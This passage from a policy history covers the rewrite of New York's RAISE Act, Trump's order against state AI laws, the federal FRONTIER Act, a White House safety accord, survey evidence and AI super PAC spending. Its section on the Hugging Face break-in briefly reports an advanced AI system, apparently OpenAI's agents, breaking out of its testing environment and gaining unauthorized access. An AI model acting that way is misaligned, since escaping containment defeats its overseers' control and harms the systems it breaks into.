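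Supporters of the bill also cited China. Bores pointed to a cyberattack in which, according to Anthropic, a group probably sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's model. Anthropic disclosed the attack voluntarily, and Bores thought the law should require such disclosures. The June bill might well have required this one, since it covered unauthorized use of a model when that use showed an increased risk of critical harm.

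Another, weaker argument about China concerned the bill's rule on distilled models. When Hochul proposed dropping the rule, an unnamed source complained, "They just let China off the hook." The rule was meant to reach companies like DeepSeek, according to Lapowsky in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. But the bill's $100 million threshold applied to those companies too. Judging by the $6 million reported for training DeepSeek's best-known model, the June bill would not have covered it either.

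### How a chapter amendment works

Before signing the RAISE Act, Hochul negotiated changes to it in the form of a chapter amendment, a separate bill that the legislature passes the next year. She negotiated such amendments to many of the more than 100 bills she still had to settle in late 2025, according to WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025).

The procedure gives the governor a strong position. She could veto the RAISE Act if its sponsors refused her terms, and they had already spent more than a year on it. The procedure also gives lobbyists a second chance to influence a bill, this time while the governor and sponsors negotiate in private. Opponents of the RAISE Act had six months between its passage and signing.

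Once the governor has signed, the legislature could in theory break its promise to amend the law, but legislators need the governor's trust for the next year's bills. Gounardes's spokesman, Billy Richling, said they would not be "doing our jobs correctly" if they had not passed the RAISE amendment by March 19, when the original law was due to take effect.

Legislators passed the amendment just in time. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the Assembly approved it on March 11, the legislature sent it to Hochul on March 20, and she signed it on March 27. So the June version, including its ban on risky releases, was apparently in force for eight days.

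### The December bargaining

Hochul opened the negotiations on December 9 by replacing the whole bill with SB 53, almost word for word. One of Lapowsky's sources described her message as "Take it or leave it." Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that legislators considered the text too weak and that a veto looked likely if she would not compromise.

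She changed her position slightly. The table compares the bill passed in June, her opening proposal as journalists described it, and the text enacted in March, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Provision | Passed June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Enacted March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as Hochul's proposal |
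| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Safety plan | Must describe reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Must describe the developer's general approach | Must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the risk |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if death is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
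| What starts the clock | Learning of an incident, or reasonably believing one has happened | A definite incident | Same as the June bill |
| Theft of weights that hurts nobody | Reportable if it shows a higher risk of critical harm | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Distilled models | Special rule for those costing over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |
| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

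Gounardes and Bores won back the 72-hour deadline, but it now applies to far fewer events. The final law mostly covers incidents that have already caused serious harm, so it probably would not require reporting of the cyberattack that Bores had used to argue for disclosure.

The small changes in wording, from "approaches" to "handles" and the addition of "in detail", may matter because a company can easily keep a vague promise. If it has to describe the tests it runs and what it does when a model fails them, the attorney general has something definite to enforce.

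The sponsors' most important gain was probably a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which developers will pay for and which has no equivalent in California. The office can write rules to carry out the law, consider further reporting requirements and require companies to send it their frameworks. It could hardly use its rules to restore the release ban, but it might try to use them to require reports of thefts that hurt nobody. Companies could then argue in court that legislators deliberately left those thefts out of the law.

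New York also improved on California's federal compliance pathway. A company that reports an incident under a federal standard must send New York a copy at the same time, so the state does not have to rely on a federal agency to forward it. Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country", as quoted in Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*. That claim is defensible for incident reporting and oversight, but not for whistleblower protections, which SB 53 includes and New York's final law lacks.

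The amendment broadened the law in two small ways. It lowered the number of deaths or injuries that count as a catastrophe from at least 100 to more than 50. It also dropped the $100 million cost threshold, so a small company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has to report critical safety incidents even if the training was cheap.

### How consistency favored the weaker law

In June, when no state had a frontier safety law, the patchwork argument was a reason for Hochul to veto the bill, and NetChoice told her to leave the matter to the federal government. After Newsom signed SB 53, the same argument became a reason to copy California. Lobbyists told New York officials that state laws should be uniform so companies would know what to expect, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

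Julie Samuels, who runs Tech:NYC, said in December that if New York adopted a framework similar to California's, "we've just created a national standard, which is what the country needs." When Hochul signed the bill, she similarly called it "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states."

California's law also gave Hochul a third choice. Before September, she could sign a strict bill or veto it, and either would have angered someone. Afterward, she could sign a safety law that the largest developers already had to follow in California. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the result, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Copying SB 53 looked moderate compared with a veto, and it made the bill New York's legislature had passed look extreme.

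But wanting two laws to match does not determine which one should change. California could have raised its standards to New York's, or companies could have followed the stricter law in both states. The June bill did not contradict SB 53 on the main points. For example, a company that held back a dangerous model would have broken neither law. Companies would have faced some extra paperwork and two different tests of whether they were covered, but legislators could have aligned the paperwork and the tests without dropping the release ban.

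California's text prevailed largely because it became law first. If Hochul had signed the RAISE Act in July, California legislators might have been told in September to match New York. Instead, the long wait in Albany let SB 53 become the standard for judging the New York bill. One of Lapowsky's sources said that a law "always meant to be a floor" had suddenly become the ceiling.

A better argument against the release ban is that a single state would have been deciding for the whole country, which Cruz had also argued in support of the moratorium. Companies normally release a model nationwide, so New York's attorney general could in effect have delayed a release everywhere by persuading a court that the risk was unreasonable. Critics also disliked how vague "unreasonable" was. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that it gave the attorney general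 "extraordinary discretion". These concerns are serious, but they would apply equally if no other state had an AI law.

The industry also tolerated some inconsistency between the states once New York's law was weaker. Tech:NYC (2025) called the final act "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy", even though its reporting deadline and fines differ from California's and it adds a fee and an office that can write its own rules. Matching California did not answer every objection. NetChoice had argued that requiring companies to describe how they would reduce the risk of harm violated the First Amendment, and the final law keeps that requirement.

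Copying SB 53 did little for New Yorkers, because it already bound the same companies. Lapowsky contrasted this with state privacy laws, which give rights to residents who would otherwise have none. One source saw little difference between Hochul's proposal and a veto. That was too pessimistic, because even the proposal would have given a second attorney general the power to sue, and California's might be slow to act. Bores said the final version proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The final version did go beyond SB 53 in several places, but the San Francisco Public Press found that the provisions taken from California's law were about a 95% match.

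### Other explanations

Hochul's official reason, given in her signing memorandum, was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This explains part of the rewrite. The June bill required "appropriate safeguards", while the final law lists ten subjects that a safety framework must cover. But it doesn't explain the revenue test or the smaller fines, since a $30 million fine is as specific as a $3 million one.

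Some critics thought campaign money was a better explanation. Hochul was running for re-election in 2026. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for her, according to Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect. But Bores had also co-hosted one in October that raised nearly $250,000. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul had waited so long so that she could collect from both sides. Without a figure for the industry's fundraisers, it is unclear which side gave her more.

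The governor's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, denied any connection. "Campaign donations have no impact on government decisions," she told Transformer, adding that Hochul judged legislation on its merits. A governor's office would say this whether or not it was true, but no public document contradicts it.

Fear of attack ads may also have influenced Hochul. The super PAC Leading the Future had more than $100 million and announced in November that it would spend millions against Bores. Bores told Rolling Stone that he took this as "a message to the governor", as quoted in Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared Hochul. Both were guessing about her motives. Gounardes, who was one of the negotiators, had better evidence of pressure on them. He said they "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" while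 working on the amendment.

President Trump's executive order against state AI laws was also imminent when Hochul sent her proposal. He signed it two days later, on December 11, and CNBC had reported in November that the White House was drafting it. She may have hoped that a law resembling California's would be easier to defend, or that the two states would be stronger together. In public, she contrasted her approach with the order's, writing on X that she wanted to protect people from AI's dangers and Washington did not. The order could have given her a reason to sign something, but it did not require her to choose the weaker text.

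The rewrite was also typical of Hochul. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) described how she has long steered between policies backed by labor unions and those backed by industry. That week she also signed a bill restricting government use of AI and rejected one on health-data privacy. Her first proposal for the RAISE Act went further than Tech:NYC wanted, so she was not simply adopting the group's requests. According to Lapowsky's sources, the group had preferred some of the act's wording to SB 53's.

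The evidence that the consistency argument motivated Hochul is stronger than the evidence for any private motive. She repeated the argument after lobbyists made it, and her first draft nearly copied California's law. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that her office had insisted on following California and that the sponsors had failed to persuade it otherwise, but he promised to try again. Donations or fear of the super PAC may still have made her more receptive, in which case consistency would have given her a respectable reason for a choice she had already made.

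## After the moratorium: the executive order and what federal bills offered in exchange

The campaign to override state AI laws continued after the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025. Republicans in Congress tried again that autumn and failed, and President Trump then targeted the laws by executive order. In 2026, supporters of preemption began to offer federal duties for frontier developers in exchange, some of them stricter than anything in SB 53.

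### The defense bill and the December order

In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were "again shopping language" to stop states from enforcing AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. But unlike the budget bill that had carried the moratorium, a defense bill usually needs some Democratic votes in the Senate. Supporters of preemption had not agreed on any federal safety rules that might have won those votes, and the final defense bill left it out.

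Trump signed the order, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on December 11. He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." He complained that fifty sets of rules were hard to follow, particularly for startups, and accused some states of regulating beyond their borders and forcing ideological bias into models. The only law he singled out was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which concerns biased decisions about people rather than catastrophes.

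The order gave federal officials several jobs:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only responsibility would be to challenge state AI laws.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- The Commerce Department was to deny listed states some of the money left in the $42 billion broadband program. Other agencies were to consider withholding grants unless a state agreed not to enforce its AI law while it received the money.
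- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models change truthful answers.
- Two of Trump's advisers were to draft a preemption law for Congress.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act were most vulnerable to the executive order because of their disclosure requirements. The commerce secretary's list had to include laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and both laws consist mainly of duties to disclose. By replacing a duty of care with duties to publish, Senator Wiener had opened SB 53 to the kind of free-speech challenge NetChoice had raised against New York's bill.

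Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centers or a state's own use of AI. These exemptions applied only to the proposed legislation, so the litigation task force could still sue over a child safety law. Frontier safety laws got no exemption, just as in the Blackburn–Cruz compromise.

### What the order could do to a state law

An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state statute. If the Commerce Department had put SB 53 on its list, the law would have stayed in force, and a developer that took down its safety framework would still have risked a fine from California. To block the law, the Justice Department or a company would have had to persuade a judge that it violated the Constitution or conflicted with federal law.

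The Supreme Court's ruling on California's pork law makes the interstate commerce argument harder to win. The Federal Communications Commission regulates communication by wire and radio, and Congress probably did not give it any power over what AI developers publish about their models. Agencies can attach conditions to grants only if Congress allows them. In June 2025, Cruz had tried to tie the same broadband program to state AI laws, so a state could argue that the administration was imposing a condition the Senate had rejected.

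The threat could work even without a victory in court, because a state legislator who fears losing broadband money or paying for a long lawsuit may weaken or drop a bill.

White House pressure may have influenced Colorado. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the state had repealed the law that Trump attacked, although a federal proposal still singled it out. But Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law in August 2025, months before the executive order, so White House pressure cannot fully explain the repeal.

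In August 2026 the Justice Department supported xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). The department filed a statement of interest, which gives the judge the government's opinion but does not suspend the law. Minnesota's ban resembles the deepfake laws that had helped turn senators against the moratorium, and it has little to do with a race for the most capable models.

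The frontier laws have lasted longer than Colorado's, and Trump's order had not stopped states from writing them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and SB 53 took effect three weeks after he signed it. By June 2026, a frontier safety bill had also passed in Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### The Great American AI Act

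On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Trahan, of Massachusetts, wrote that she was moved by the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the two argued that AI policy could be "built to last" only if both parties wrote it.

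*Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Lori Trahan's office, describes a three-year ban on states enforcing laws specifically aimed at the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws and ordinary lawsuits would continue. In exchange, federal law would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and pay for outside audits.

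In July the sponsors introduced a revised version of the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The table compares both versions with the moratorium the House passed in 2025.

| | House moratorium, May 2025 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | Most laws regulating AI | Laws aimed at developing AI models | New duties on developers concerning disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
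| Length | 10 years | 3 years | No end date |
| Who has the main federal duties | Nobody | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both over three years |
| Outside audits | None | By licensed organizations | Yearly, plus reviews of the very largest developers at least every six months |
| Incident reports | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
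| Highest fine under the transparency rules | None | $1 million a day | $1 million a day for each violation |
| Role for state attorneys general | None | Receive reports and seek injunctions | Receive reports and sue |

Under the moratorium, states would have given up their laws and received nothing in exchange. The June draft would have replaced California's SB 53 with a similar federal law that had the same revenue threshold and reporting deadlines. It also included outside audits and protection for contractors who report violations, which California legislators had cut from SB 53 in September 2025. Its fines were also much larger. A company that went 90 days without publishing a framework could have owed $90 million under the draft, compared with $1 million in California if a court counted the delay as one violation.

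### What the FRONTIER Act restored and what it would cost the states

The July bill went further. It would require developers to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. Legislators in California and New York had limited that duty to thefts that cause death or injury. Developers would also have to report a loss of control that injures nobody, so the bill would probably have required OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that helps people build a cyber weapon, although California had removed assistance with cyberattacks from SB 53.

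The spending test covers some startups that have only the lighter duties under SB 53. For example, a lab that takes in $20 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI would pass both three-year thresholds. A lab with no revenue would still avoid the main federal duties, however much it spent.

For the largest developers, the federal bill would have licensed reviewers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. SB 53 has no comparable test because it mainly holds companies to their own promises. But the federal bill sets no fine for a developer that answers the reviewers on time and rejects their advice, though federal regulations might add one.

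If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the commerce secretary could order a developer to stop training, releasing or internally using a model. None of the three state bills gave an official this power. A provisional order could last 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. In exchange, companies would get some protection, because no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe in any other way.

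In exchange, states would give up authority permanently. The June draft would have barred state laws for three years, but the July bill's bar has no end date. Federal officials could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, a limit Anthropic had unsuccessfully asked California to adopt in 2024. The July bill also dropped the whistleblower protections, although SB 53's would probably survive because the bill does not preempt state law on that subject.

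The preemption clause bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, but it is unclear whether this covers SB 53. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new, since they took effect in January 2026. But the sponsors said they wanted a uniform standard, and a court might well read the clause as the sponsors intended.

The clause also covers disclosure, audits and incident reports but does not mention bans on releasing dangerous models. Read literally, it would override the mild state laws that passed but might allow stricter bills like those Newsom vetoed and Hochul rewrote. Companies would surely argue that a state ban conflicts with the federal system of emergency orders.

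### Objections and the state of the bill

Safety advocates thought the June draft gave away too much for too little. One group told Roll Call that the draft did not do enough to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". A commission of House Democrats said it "does not meet the enormity" of the issue, as quoted in McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The July changes partly won over some critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had campaigned against the moratorium, responded with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

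Another objection is that nobody can cleanly separate developing a model from using it. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* raised this problem and asked whether preemption left states enough room to regulate. For example, if a state required chatbots to refuse to help teenagers plan self-harm, the rule would concern how people use a chatbot, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply. The July bill partly solved this by letting states keep laws that protect minors, but a similar rule protecting adults would remain in doubt.

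Trump objected to the federal regulation the bills offered in exchange. As of mid-September, he "remains opposed to regulation", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His December order had called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, which is hard to reconcile with a bill that includes prison terms and licensed auditors.

State officials resisted the moratorium but were open to a federal law. A bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress in September 2026 to create a comprehensive framework immediately, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

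The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson in September to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but were unlikely to act quickly.

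If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the Democrats' midterm gains will not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard.

### The White House accord

While Congress debated, the White House negotiated a voluntary safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Trump and the six companies signed it on September 29, 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Vice President Vance presented it as proof that working with AI companies was better than regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and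 industry accord*.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met with the administration's AI task force. Each agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

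Opponents of SB 53's audits had argued that too few qualified auditors existed. That argument is weaker now that six companies have promised to find auditors in less than a month, though they may do so by hiring firms with little experience of frontier models, since the accord sets no penalty for a poor audit. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

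### Whether the Hugging Face break-in changed the argument

Supporters of SB 1047 had to defend a bill about models that did not yet exist, but after July 2026 officials could point to an actual incident. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week" and that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors". Her statement appears in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire".

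Members of both parties also introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", citing the break-in (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). Even the Justice Department, which Trump had told to sue states over their AI laws, formed a second task force in November to coordinate enforcement against AI misuse (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

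But the change had begun earlier. Trahan credited Mythos for her support of the June draft, and Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models days before she and Obernolte released the draft. The FRONTIER Act's text is dated July 22, the same week as the news that Houchin mentioned, but its section on emergency orders is about sixteen pages long, so the sponsors had probably written most of it before they heard about the break-in. They already had the idea before the incident, which gave them a vivid example and made the matter more urgent.

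Houchin and Obernolte still accepted the premise of a race but drew a different conclusion from it. Houchin said that innovation and guardrails were "both necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries", and Obernolte promised that the United States would remain the global leader.

### How much the opponents conceded

Representative Scott Peters of California changed his position more clearly than most. In August 2024 he signed the House Democrats' letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. Two years later he sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which included yearly audits and a power to stop a model. He still wanted one national rule instead of "a fifty-state patchwork", but he now accepted duties at least as demanding as some he had opposed in California.

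The emergency power is a particularly large concession for anyone worried about China. If American developers lead by about 30 weeks, a 45-day order against the leading company would use up roughly a fifth of that lead, assuming no other American company was close behind. Sponsors who support such an order cannot also believe that every delay is too dangerous.

The companies conceded less. OpenAI and Meta both opposed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits from 2026, but both have now promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of that year. OpenAI could say it had always wanted the federal government to take the lead. At the White House, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine. California's working group had made a similar case for disclosure in 2025.

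The administration changed its position least. In December 2025 Trump wanted companies free of "cumbersome" rules. Ten months later he signed an accord that asked them to submit to audits, but he did not agree to make audits a legal requirement. Nobody in these negotiations accepted the states' authority either, since the federal bills offered duties for developers in exchange for displacing state law. In early December 2026, California could fine large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, but no federal agency could fine them for missing the accord's deadline.

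## How voters responded: polls, experiments and the 2026 elections

Surveys find broad support among Americans for regulating AI. When researchers made people choose between rules that protect safety and rules that promote innovation, people chose safety more often. In 2026 AI companies and investors spent tens of millions of dollars on elections, partly to defeat legislators who write safety rules. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, lost his race for Congress, while Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won his race.

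### An experiment on safety and innovation

Asking people whether they want AI to be safe reveals little, because safety sounds good when the question mentions no downside. Opponents of the state bills said the bills would reduce innovation. A conjoint experiment comes closer to measuring how people weigh safety against innovation. Researchers show people two proposals that differ in several features, ask them to pick one, and repeat this with new, randomly generated combinations. Because each feature varies independently, the researchers can estimate how much it changes the chance that people pick a proposal.

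In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used this method in December 2025 to survey 14,239 adults in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". It also specified whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. For example, a person might have to choose between a national safety rule from the government and an international innovation rule from companies.

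Across all seven countries, people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps on who should develop the rules and at what level were only about three points each.

The 12 points understate the preference for safety because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of the pairs, so purpose could not affect those choices. When one proposal was for safety and the other for innovation, a rough calculation suggests that people chose safety about 60% of the time and innovation about 40%.

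Americans, like the British and the Germans, had one of the strongest preferences for safety over innovation. Americans wanted the government rather than companies to develop the rules, and had no clear preference between national and international ones. Asked separately whether AI requires regulation, they averaged 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. Chinese respondents averaged slightly more, 5.6, but their preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance. Someone worried about the race could take this as a sign that China's public would put less pressure on its developers to slow down, though the public may have little influence either way because China's leaders do not have to win competitive elections.

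Left-leaning and right-leaning people had similar preferences. Preferences varied more with how risky, unpredictable and personally threatening people found AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which used a 2023 American survey, also found that people who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support regulation.

The two studies differ on trust. Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted AI companies were less willing to restrict AI, while those who trusted the government were more willing. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between either kind of trust and support for regulation. This may be because the questions were different. Respondents in the 2023 survey considered slowing AI development or banning advanced systems, while those in 2025 only had to agree that AI "requires regulation". Someone who trusts OpenAI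 could agree with that and still oppose a ban.

The seven-country experiment is only indirect evidence about the state bills. None of its proposals was a state law, so it cannot show whether Americans prefer state or federal rules. It also did not cover catastrophes, so a respondent who chose "people's safety" may have been thinking of an unfair hiring program or a faulty police camera rather than a biological weapon.

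Lundgren and Tallberg also did not tell respondents that regulation might help China. The closest they came was a short text before the questions about warfare, which described the risks of military AI and its benefits, including an advantage on the battlefield. Respondents still preferred safety about as strongly as they did for policing and the workplace. This suggests that a military argument does not automatically make voters give up safety, but the text was much milder than Ted Cruz's warning about China, and it presented the risks as well. Voters who hear only the warning might react differently.

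### How the question changes the answer

The same experiment shows how much a poll's result depends on the question. People chose between proposals and also rated each one from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support"). They chose safety proposals more often than innovation proposals, but their average rating of innovation proposals was still above the midpoint.

A trade association could therefore commission a poll with only the rating question, such as "Do you support or oppose regulation that strengthens technological innovation in AI?", and truthfully report that the public was in favor. A safety group could ask the same respondents to choose between innovation and safety, and just as truthfully report that more of them chose safety.

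Respondents also favored whichever proposal came first, choosing it 55.8% of the time. Safety and innovation came first equally often, so this does not distort the main result. But the first proposal's advantage was about 12 points, more than half of safety's advantage of about 21 points when the two purposes competed directly. This suggests that many respondents had no firm view.

Some respondents were not reading closely. In the United States, 43.5% failed a test that required them to select two particular answers and ignore the apparent question. The test was hard, and across the seven countries the people who passed it preferred safety slightly more strongly than the whole sample did.

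The best-known figure about New York's RAISE Act is that 84% of New Yorkers supported it. The San Francisco Public Press reported this, citing "polls", but did not name the pollster or sponsor, or give the sample size or question wording. Few New Yorkers can have known about the bill's $100 million threshold or its 72-hour deadline, so most were probably reacting to whatever short description they heard. Their answers might well have depended on whether that description mentioned disaster prevention or startups leaving New York.

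New Yorkers probably liked the idea of an AI safety law, because even a poorly worded poll would have to be very misleading to produce 84% support for an unpopular idea. But the figure does not show that they preferred the bill the legislature passed in June 2025 to the weaker text Governor Hochul signed in March 2026. Someone who wanted "an AI safety law" could have been satisfied with either.

### The money on each side

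Both sides in the dispute over AI regulation set up super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The best-funded opponent of state AI laws was Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its main rival was Public First, run by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. Each network had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

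| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's two super PACs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards | Mostly to elect pro-technology candidates in California and counter AI bills that Meta considers burdensome |
| Main funders | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna | Nongovernmental organizations, $30 million; Anthropic, $20 million | Meta, $65 million |
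| Spending on Bores's race | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him | No figure reported |

Leading the Future said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead. Stan (2026) wrote more bluntly in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the super PACs supported by OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed them.

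The timing of the campaign against Bores fits the second description. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that Leading the Future had opposed his original bill but accepted the modified version that became law. The group kept spending against him after Hochul signed the weaker text. By then, defeating Bores could not change the RAISE Act, but it could keep him out of Congress and warn other legislators.

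When the group announced its opposition to Bores, it said that laws like his would help China win the race for AI leadership. In the last weeks of the primary, it repeatedly said that Anthropic had bought him. Josh Vlasto, one of the group's leaders, said that Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. The group also called his views extreme.

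The change of subject made sense in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Several of Leading the Future's donors were major donors to President Trump, and Democrats there were more likely to share the group's stated dislike of corporate money than its fear of Chinese AI. Bores's rivals repeated the accusation. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, told him in a debate, "You’re in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic."

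Carson denied that Public First was Anthropic's tool. He said it had raised its $30 million from other organizations before Anthropic contributed, and described the contest as one between "two philosophical movements", each with wealthy supporters. But Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz both had a financial interest in AI rules, so New Yorkers who disliked corporate influence could not avoid it by voting for or against Bores.

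In August, Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that super PACs on both sides were spending on state races as well as congressional ones. The state spending may matter more for laws like SB 53, because state legislators write them.

### Bores's defeat

Bores ran in the June 23 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, which covers much of central Manhattan. He came second to Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly.

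| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Others | 16,594 | 15.4% |

Leading the Future and Public First together spent about $23 million on the race, or more than $200 per vote cast. Bores's own campaign had raised $3.7 million by early June. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million more to support Bores.

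Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but it is hard to say how much its money contributed. Public First spent nearly twice as much on the other side. A mid-May Emerson College poll had Lasher at 22% and Bores at 20%, with 32% undecided. Lasher won by about 4,300 votes, a margin small enough that the ads against Bores could have caused his defeat. It is equally possible that Bores would have lost by much more without the attention Leading the Future brought him. Before the attacks he was a state legislator with little national profile, and by June he was widely known as the candidate AI investors wanted to stop.

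Lasher had other advantages, including endorsements from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, and several prominent local officials. He won the Upper West Side comfortably and did better than expected on the Upper East Side, while Bores was strongest in neighborhoods with younger residents. Bores had to explain his years at Palantir, which he said he had left over its work on immigration enforcement. NPR's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026) listed Israel, generational change and the role of big technology companies in elections among the issues that divided Democrats in the city's primaries that day.

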